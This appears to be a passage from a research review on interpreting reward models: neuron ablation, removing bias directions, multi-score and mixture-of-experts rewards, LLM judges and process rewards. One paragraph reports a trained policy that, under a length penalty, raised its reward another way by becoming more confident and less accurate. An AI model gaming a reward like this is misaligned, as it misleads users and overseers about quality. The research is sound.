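Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied individual neurons in smaller networks. They started from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained separate reward models from each language model on the helpfulness comparisons in the HH data, the harmlessness comparisons, and both together. Three random seeds for each combination gave 54 reward models. They trained all the weights, so LoRA didn't limit the drift.

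Accuracy depended heavily on the training objective. On XSTest, which includes harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, the helpfulness models were right on 91 per cent of the prompts that deserved an answer and 12 per cent of those that deserved a refusal. The harmlessness models scored 6 and 99 per cent, and the models trained on both objectives scored 64 and 86 per cent.

To find the neurons responsible, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked MLP neurons by their average activation on the relevant data and set the top 10 per cent to zero. The helpfulness models then scored an average of 7 percentage points lower on helpfulness tasks, and the harmlessness models 12 points lower on harmlessness tasks. The harmlessness results varied widely by base model, from a loss of 24.5 points for SmolLM2 1.7B to a gain of 0.2 for GPT-2 Large.

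Removing these neurons often improved accuracy on the opposite objective, so Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons also suppress that objective. But random guessing would produce much the same pattern. In the harmlessness models, XSTest accuracy fell from 99 to 71 per cent on prompts that should be refused and rose from 6 to 33 per cent on prompts that should be answered, both moving towards the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The scores also clustered closer to zero after the removal, as they would if the models were losing the ability to tell responses apart.

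### Whether the important neurons were inherited

Tanwar and Atanasova also tried ranking neurons by how much their activations differed from those of "the corresponding base RM", but neurons selected by average activation had more influence on accuracy. The paper doesn't define "base RM". If it means the language model before preference training, the result fits Riggs and Brinkmann's idea of reuse, because the neurons whose activations changed most in training were not the most influential. If it means another trained reward model, the comparison can't show what came from pretraining.

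Setting neurons to zero also favours ranking them by activation, regardless of their activation before training. Suppose training raises one neuron's activation from 3.0 to 3.1 and another's from 0.1 to 0.6. Zeroing them removes 3.1 and 0.6, so the first neuron will probably look more important, even though training changed the second five times as much. Tanwar and Atanasova tried replacing activations with their averages instead, but accuracy then ranged from 7 to 79 per cent across models, so they continued to use zeroing.

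A more direct test would restore each neuron in the reward model to its value in the original language model on the same text. This would undo only what training changed, and the tokens would line up because the text is identical.

Of all the neurons in the helpfulness or harmlessness sets, about half were in both, compared with 30 per cent for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the two objectives share some concepts. But both reward models started from the same language model, so a neuron that was already highly active on conversations would probably appear in both sets. Running the original language model on the HH data would show how much of the overlap was there before preference training.

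In the models trained on both objectives, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons unique to one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. Group size explains some of this difference. If the two original sets were equally large and half of their combined neurons were shared, the shared group would be twice as large as either unique group.

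Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness model into a model trained on both objectives, and did the same with a harmlessness model. They recorded +1 if the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry conflicting information about harmlessness, but the evidence that they do so for helpfulness is weak.

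These patches avoid Nadaf's alignment problem if each model processes the same text. They also require that both models came from the same language model and that neither changed too much, because otherwise neuron 500 in one would not correspond to neuron 500 in the other. Researchers could use the same correspondence to patch between a reward model and its base model.

### Removing a direction before the reward head

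*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used interventions to correct biases in five already trained reward models. Three are from Skywork's second series and share a training pipeline but have different base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The others are a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one based on DeBERTa, which is not a decoder transformer.

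To measure length bias, they gave each reward model three answers to school mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. They subtracted the average final hidden state of the short correct answers from that of the padded ones and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction, $p$, from the hidden state $h$:

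$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in most experiments. If the reward head is linear, the new score is

$$w_r^\top h' = \big(w_r - \alpha\,(w_r^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h.$$

The intervention is therefore equivalent to editing the reward head, which Nadaf had proposed as future work. It leaves the backbone unchanged, so it can only alter how the head weighs information the backbone already provides.

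The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short answer, before | Short answer, after | Padded answer, before | Padded answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
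| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |

The four newer models penalised padding, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias towards long answers. Removing the length direction repaired most of the damage in three of them but made little difference to Skywork's Llama-based model. DeBERTa's 83.7 per cent came from its preference for length, and it did no better than guessing once the direction was removed.

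Fein and colleagues used the same method on hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 9 to 31 points. After they removed the hedging direction, the effect of adding the phrase ranged from a 2-point drop to a 4-point gain. In Skywork's Llama-based model, the drop shrank from 27.1 points to 0.8.

The corrected models also penalised hedging more selectively. Before the intervention, on one set of general-knowledge questions, Skywork's Llama-based model preferred the direct version of a correct answer over the hedged version 99 per cent of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly and 87 per cent when it didn't. After the intervention, these figures fell to 74 and 23 per cent, so the penalty depended much more on whether the model ranked the plain answers correctly.

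Other biases responded less consistently. In multiple-choice questions based on the mathematics problems, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. Removing the position directions reduced this to 4.3 points. After the same treatment, the standard deviation for Skywork's Llama-based model was about 7.7 points.

The right removal strength also varied by model. When answers ended in a confidence label of "low", "medium" or "high", fully removing the related directions raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model. In Skywork's Llama-based model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged.

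Removing the length direction reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1. Fein and colleagues report that the corrected models were not inferior, but their criterion allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

Removing a direction can also change the size of the scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. Shrinking every gap by a factor of four would have the same effect on RLHF as quadrupling the penalty weight β, so a developer might need to adjust β after the correction.

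### Biases that one direction doesn't capture

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models scored agreement with the user above the correct answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

On a set of reasoning questions, removing an "agreement" direction from Skywork's Llama-based model reduced this harmful agreement from 30.5 to 17.7 per cent. But it also reduced helpful agreement, where a user's correct suggestion leads the model to the right answer, from 35.9 to 16.0 per cent.

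Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final hidden states to distinguish agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that distinguished padded answers from short ones had an AUC above 0.99 in four of the five models. A direction for agreement may exist, but the final hidden state contains little linear information about whether the agreement is justified, and editing a linear head cannot add that information.

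A correction that works on test data may still have unwanted effects once a policy trains against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama using Skywork's Llama-based reward model and an explicit penalty on length. The policy's answers became shorter, but it raised its score in another way, and its answers became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of the last two changes appeared without the penalty.

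Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. They recommend having a policy select responses or learn to write them using the corrected reward, then checking several traits at once in those responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, including Fein and colleagues' method, has enough reported evidence to show that it succeeded.

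Fein and colleagues tested their length correction by having each reward model pick the best of 64 responses. On new mathematics problems, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. These results are encouraging for the length correction, but they don't show whether the selected answers became more confident or sycophantic. The experiment with a length penalty also doesn't show that removing a direction would cause such a shift.

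### A test of inherited style

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to the text, relative to the median of the other nine. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores.

Their results are relevant to one possible explanation for Christian and colleagues' findings, that a reward model's score partly reflects the probability its base model assigns to a response. If so, each reward model should give higher scores to text to which its own base model assigns unusually high probability. Skywork's two eight-billion-parameter reward models can be compared to test this, because they share a training pipeline but have different base models.

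| Reward model | Correlation with Llama 3.1 8B | Correlation with Qwen3 8B | Correlation with Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Changing the base model made almost no difference. Both reward models correlated most strongly with Qwen2.5 7B, which is the base of neither. These style preferences therefore seem more likely to come from the shared preference data than from the base models. The measure subtracts whatever the ten language models have in common, so reward models could still favour text to which any language model would assign high probability. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, so differences between prompts may account for part of them.

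## Reward models that differ by more than a scalar head

Most of the intervention experiments used Skywork's Llama-based reward model, which has one backbone, one weight vector and one score, read at the last token. Other designs change at least one of these, and the change affects which interpretability methods carry over.

### ArmoRM's 19 scores

ArmoRM was the other model in Nadaf's experiments. Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed it to let people see why a response scored well (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). They froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B and added a linear layer that returns 19 scores. They trained this layer on eight datasets to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness, verbosity and honesty.

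A second small network, the gate, decides how much each score counts. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and returns 19 weights, none negative, that sum to 1. A mathematics question can therefore get different weights from a request for dangerous information. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on comparisons, with the rest of the network frozen. Because most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity, they also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. If $w_i$ is the weight vector for score $i$, $g_i(x)$ its gate weight and $\lambda_i$ the size of its verbosity correction, then, ignoring constants, the final score is

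$$R(x,y) = w(x)^\top h(x,y), \qquad w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbosity}}\big).$$

The reward direction $w(x)$ depends on the prompt but not the response, because the gate takes its input from a token before the response. Once a researcher has computed $w(x)$ for a prompt, the logit lens and attribution work on responses to that prompt as they do on an ordinary reward model. To score SAE features, the researcher can take the dot product of each feature direction with the 19 weight vectors once, then combine the results using each prompt's gate weights.

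Nadaf averages the 19 vectors, giving each a weight of about 0.053, which can be far from the weight the model uses. On the model's download page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the three largest coefficients for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". They are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following, so the average has the wrong sign for verbosity on this prompt.

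Interventions need more care because removing a component at every token also changes the prompt's hidden state, which changes the gate's weights. Attribution at the last token misses this effect on the score. A researcher can separate this effect from the component's other effects by repeating the experiment with the gate's weights held at their original values.

An SAE trained on the original Bradley-Terry model would work equally well on ArmoRM because the two have the same frozen backbone, but an SAE trained on Llama 3 might not.

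### Whether the labels fit

ArmoRM's 19 scores are in effect named linear probes on the last hidden state. If one predicts honesty ratings well, that state contains information related to the ratings, but the score could still respond to something that only correlates with honesty.

The score names also don't fully describe what the scores measure. The honesty score predicts GPT-4's ratings, while the correctness score predicts ratings from human annotators. There are two helpfulness scores, one for each kind of rater, and the readability score is for code. The model returns the scores as a list of numbers without names, so an auditor who has the names in the wrong order will get no error message.

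The synonyms example also shows that an explanation listing the largest contributions can be arithmetically exact and still mislead its reader. Code complexity got the largest coefficient, though it has no obvious connection to synonyms. This can happen because the gate's training loss favours any weights that help predict people's choices, whether or not the labels suit the prompt.

A little evidence suggests that the labels fit. For one response to the synonyms prompt, human annotators gave ratings of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, which is reasonably close, but this is only one example. Wang and colleagues' main test used only the combined score, which reached 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone. This improvement doesn't validate the individual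 labels, because a gate can get good results from badly labelled scores.

High correlations between the scores wouldn't show that the labels are wrong either, because better responses tend to be better in several ways at once, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out. A more informative test would use pairs of responses that differ on one attribute. HelpSteer2 has separate human ratings for the five attributes in the synonyms example, so a researcher could select pairs that differ in verbosity but hardly at all in the other four. If the verbosity score ranked these pairs correctly and the other 18 scores did much worse, the verbosity label would be specific as well as accurate.

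*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) removes the gate. Its model averages five scores, so each contributes one-fifth of its value on every prompt. This makes the arithmetic easier to follow, but the five labels would need the same test.

### Mixture-of-experts reward models

ArmoRM scores 19 attributes that its developers chose in advance. A sparse mixture-of-experts reward model instead has separate scoring heads, called experts, that learn what to score from ordinary comparisons, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. Researchers then have to work out what each expert does. An earlier method collected the prompts on which an expert had the highest routing weight and asked a language model to describe them.

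Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, argue that this reveals which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. They trained 20 linear experts on a frozen three-billion-parameter Generalizable Reward Model. For expert $k$, with routing weight $\pi_k(x)$ and score $r_k$, they define the contribution contrast as

$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big).$$

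Suppose one expert has the following values on three pairs:

| Pair | Routing weight | Score gap | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.05 |

Ranking by routing weight selects pair 1, where the expert scores the two responses almost the same, while ranking by score gap selects pair 3, where the expert has almost no influence on the result. Ranking by contribution contrast selects pair 2. Wang and colleagues gave a language model the ten pairs with the largest contrasts for each expert and asked it to describe the pattern. It described one expert trained on Reddit data as "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps", which covers both the kind of prompt and the kind of answer.

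Another language model tested the descriptions by judging whether new examples matched them, and its judgements were then correlated with the experts' contrasts. On Reddit data the correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for an earlier mixture-of-experts model described by routing weights and 0.16 for SARM, the reward model with a built-in SAE. The descriptions therefore predict an expert's behaviour better than the alternatives do, but only moderately well. On a second dataset, three of the 20 experts got the same description, about following output formats exactly.

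They also compared the three ways of choosing pairs on a single trained model. The figures are percentages of the top-ranked Reddit pairs.

| Basis for choosing pairs | Expert and full model agree | Removing the expert reverses the preference | Expert prefers the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9 | 8.3 | 64.2 |
| Score gap | 85.6 | 7.5 | 64.9 |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4 | 7.9 | 78.9 |

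The first column favours the contribution contrast almost by definition. The model's preference is the sign of the sum of the contributions, so an expert with a large contribution will usually agree with it. The second column comes from an intervention and shows practically no difference between the methods. The contrast therefore seems to produce better descriptions, but this experiment doesn't show that it finds the pairs on which an expert matters most.

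Because the experts are linear, the combined model has a reward direction for each prompt, as ArmoRM does, so the same tools apply. The contribution contrast is a form of attribution that uses experts instead of layers. It would also work on ArmoRM's 19 scores if the verbosity correction were included.

### Generative judges

A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses and writes a verdict, such as "A" or a rating out of five. Some developers prompt an existing chat model, while others train one for the task. Both kinds keep the token head, so the logit lens and attribution apply unchanged. For example, a researcher can track the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" at the position where the verdict will appear. If the judge is a chat model with no further training, the SAEs and probes trained on it can be used directly, although they may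 work less well on judging prompts than on the text used to train them.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 50 generative judges and 9 scalar reward models, and intervened on 41 of the judges. The final verdict first became readable with the logit lens at a median of 0.91 of the way through the network, but patching the residual stream could already change it at 0.58. These positions are approximate because they tested only ten depths on a small sample of pairs. Still, patching changed the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens could read it in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. Nadaf's lens reading of 0.90 for Skywork may likewise come well after the layers that determine its preference.

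The study also bears on Nadaf's claim that attribution and intervention disagree more in reward models than in language models. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked components by attribution and by the effect of removing them. The two rankings correlated at 0.31 in generative judges and 0.32 in scalar reward models. Attribution predicts causal effects poorly in both, and the scalar head doesn't appear to make it worse. This is much stronger evidence than Nadaf's six response pairs. An earlier version of Mukherjee and Sitaram's analysis gave a correlation of about 0.97 for reward models, which they traced to a randomly initialised head.

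A judge's activations can contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. On a set of comparisons designed so that the worse answer looks better, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6 per cent of the time. Probes trained on their activations reached 84.6 per cent. Much of that accuracy came from length, since preferring the shorter answer scored 79.9 per cent on this set. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6 per cent. On Anthropic's HH comparisons, where length is a weak predictor of the right answer, the probes did no better than the verdicts averaged over both answer orders.

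Scalar reward models showed a similar gap. The correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for readings from a middle layer than for the final score. This supports the earlier suggestion that a frozen backbone may contain information about quality that a linear head can't extract from the last hidden state.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the circuits behind the verdicts of five instruction-tuned models. They asked each model for a rating from 1 to 5 and, separately, for a label such as "Yes" or "No". To get a single number to explain, they used the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities,

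$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,P(\text{rating}=r).$$

The two prompts in each of their pairs had the same number of tokens, which avoids the alignment problem in Nadaf's patching. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the two prompts.

In the middle and later layers, the rating and label circuits shared components that Feldhus and colleagues call the Latent Evaluator. Separate components near the end turned its result into the requested format. The researchers attribute inconsistent verdicts to this last stage. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

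Skywork's reward model started from one of the five models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Preference training may have kept the Latent Evaluator and replaced only the formatting stage with a reward head. A researcher could test directly whether the finding transfers by disabling the same components in both networks and checking whether Skywork's preferences collapse as the chat model's ratings do. The test would need a control for general damage, because in Llama these components aren't specific to judging. Disabling them cut accuracy on one set of factual questions from 78.5 to 47.5 per cent, about as much as disabling an equal number of random components. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling the evaluator components slightly raised accuracy on the same questions.

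Prompt wording matters for reward models that are given instructions about how to judge, which scalar reward models usually aren't. Feldhus and colleagues found that rewording the instructions changed the circuits no more than using different examples did, but renaming the labelled fields in the prompt changed them noticeably. A circuit found with one template may therefore be incomplete for another.

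Written reasoning is a bigger complication, and both studies avoided it by reading the verdict or rating at a single token. When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, changing an activation early on may change the words it writes, and through them the verdict. A researcher can keep the written reasoning fixed to measure the effect that bypasses it, then let the judge write new reasoning to measure the total effect. The second measurement takes more compute and needs repeated runs if the judge samples its words.

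A generative judge's written reasoning doesn't replace interpretability work. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes generative judges as more interpretable because they give a rationale for each judgement, but *Judging the Justification* (2026) notes that a judge can write a rationale that doesn't faithfully support its verdict. Activations can also reveal influences that the rationale leaves out. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identified directions associated with scoring bias, and moving a judge's hidden states along them raised or lowered its scores. Shifts of the same size in random directions had about a tenth of the effect.

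### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, most often in mathematics, so a ten-step solution has ten scored positions. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it is trained to give scores before the end of the response, so a lens or attribution applied at the end of step 3 explains a score that the model produces there. If the training labels marked steps as correct or incorrect, each score also has a fixed meaning, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, which are meaningful only relative to each other.

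Patching gets more complicated because a change at one step can affect the scores of all later steps. Two solutions may also have different numbers of steps, so matching them by position can pair a calculation with a conclusion. Using two solutions that are identical except for one number would avoid this mismatch.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, trained new SAEs on every layer of two seven-billion-parameter process reward models. They used activations from all tokens in 18,000 solutions, then looked for features whose activation differed between incorrect steps with high scores and all other steps. To remove a feature's influence, they set it to a range of values, computed the score for each and averaged the results according to how common each value was:

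$$\hat{R}(x) = \sum_z R(x, z)\,P(z).$$

Here $R(x,z)$ is the score with the feature set to $z$. When Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to guide a search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on the easier GSM8K.

The intervention lowered the scores of the incorrect high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and had little effect on other steps. The same intervention on random features had almost no effect on either group. Both interventions replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error alone can't explain the difference. But the paper reports the random control only for the scores, so it is less certain that the chosen features caused the gain in accuracy.

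The comparison group is also too broad. A feature that correctly detects errors would be more active on incorrect steps than on the rest, which are mostly correct, so the method might select it for removal. Comparing incorrect high-scoring steps with correct high-scoring ones would reduce this risk.

Training an SAE on a process reward model also requires choosing which tokens to use. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) argues that SAEs trained on single tokens are poorly suited to capturing properties of whole steps, and trains on steps instead. It studies language models that write solutions, not reward models. *HSRM* (2026) scores solutions using the hidden states that the language model produced at the end of each step while writing them. The language model stays frozen, so its existing SAEs and probes can be used to interpret the same hidden states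 that the scoring network receives.

### Implicit reward models

An implicit reward is the log ratio of two language models' probabilities for a response. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* notes that this leaves "no standalone, inspectable scorer". Both networks have token heads, so every standard tool runs on each, but neither contains the reward by itself. The reward is also a sum over the response's tokens, so a 200-token response has 200 positions to read in each network.

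Attribution no longer gives an exact split. The log probability of a token is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on every token's logit. This term cancels when a researcher compares two tokens at one position in one network, but not in an implicit reward, which compares the same token in two networks. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0 in the original model and 2 and 1 in the trained one. The first token's logit hasn't changed, so attribution on that logit shows no difference, but the token's log probability has fallen from −0.13 to −0.31, which lowers the reward.

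Patching is cleaner when one model was trained from the other, because a researcher can run both on the same text and copy activations from the original into the trained model. Such a pair is also well suited to a crosscoder or to running one SAE on both models.

### How common these designs are

Published sources classify reward model designs but don't count how many models use each. *RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into those that return a scalar and those that generate text. The 2026 survey divides them similarly and separately distinguishes models that score final answers from those that score steps. The *RewardBench* leaderboard includes both trained classifiers and the implicit rewards of DPO models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* has results for 188 test subjects on RewardBench 2 but doesn't break them down by design. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges and 9 scalar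 models reflect their research question, so those numbers are weak evidence of what developers use.

Scalar heads remain one of the two main designs, but we can't say what share of reward models use them. Results about a fixed $w_r$ extend to ArmoRM and to linear experts if the researcher recomputes the direction for each prompt. For generative judges, the studies of chat models before and after fine-tuning are usually more relevant than these results.
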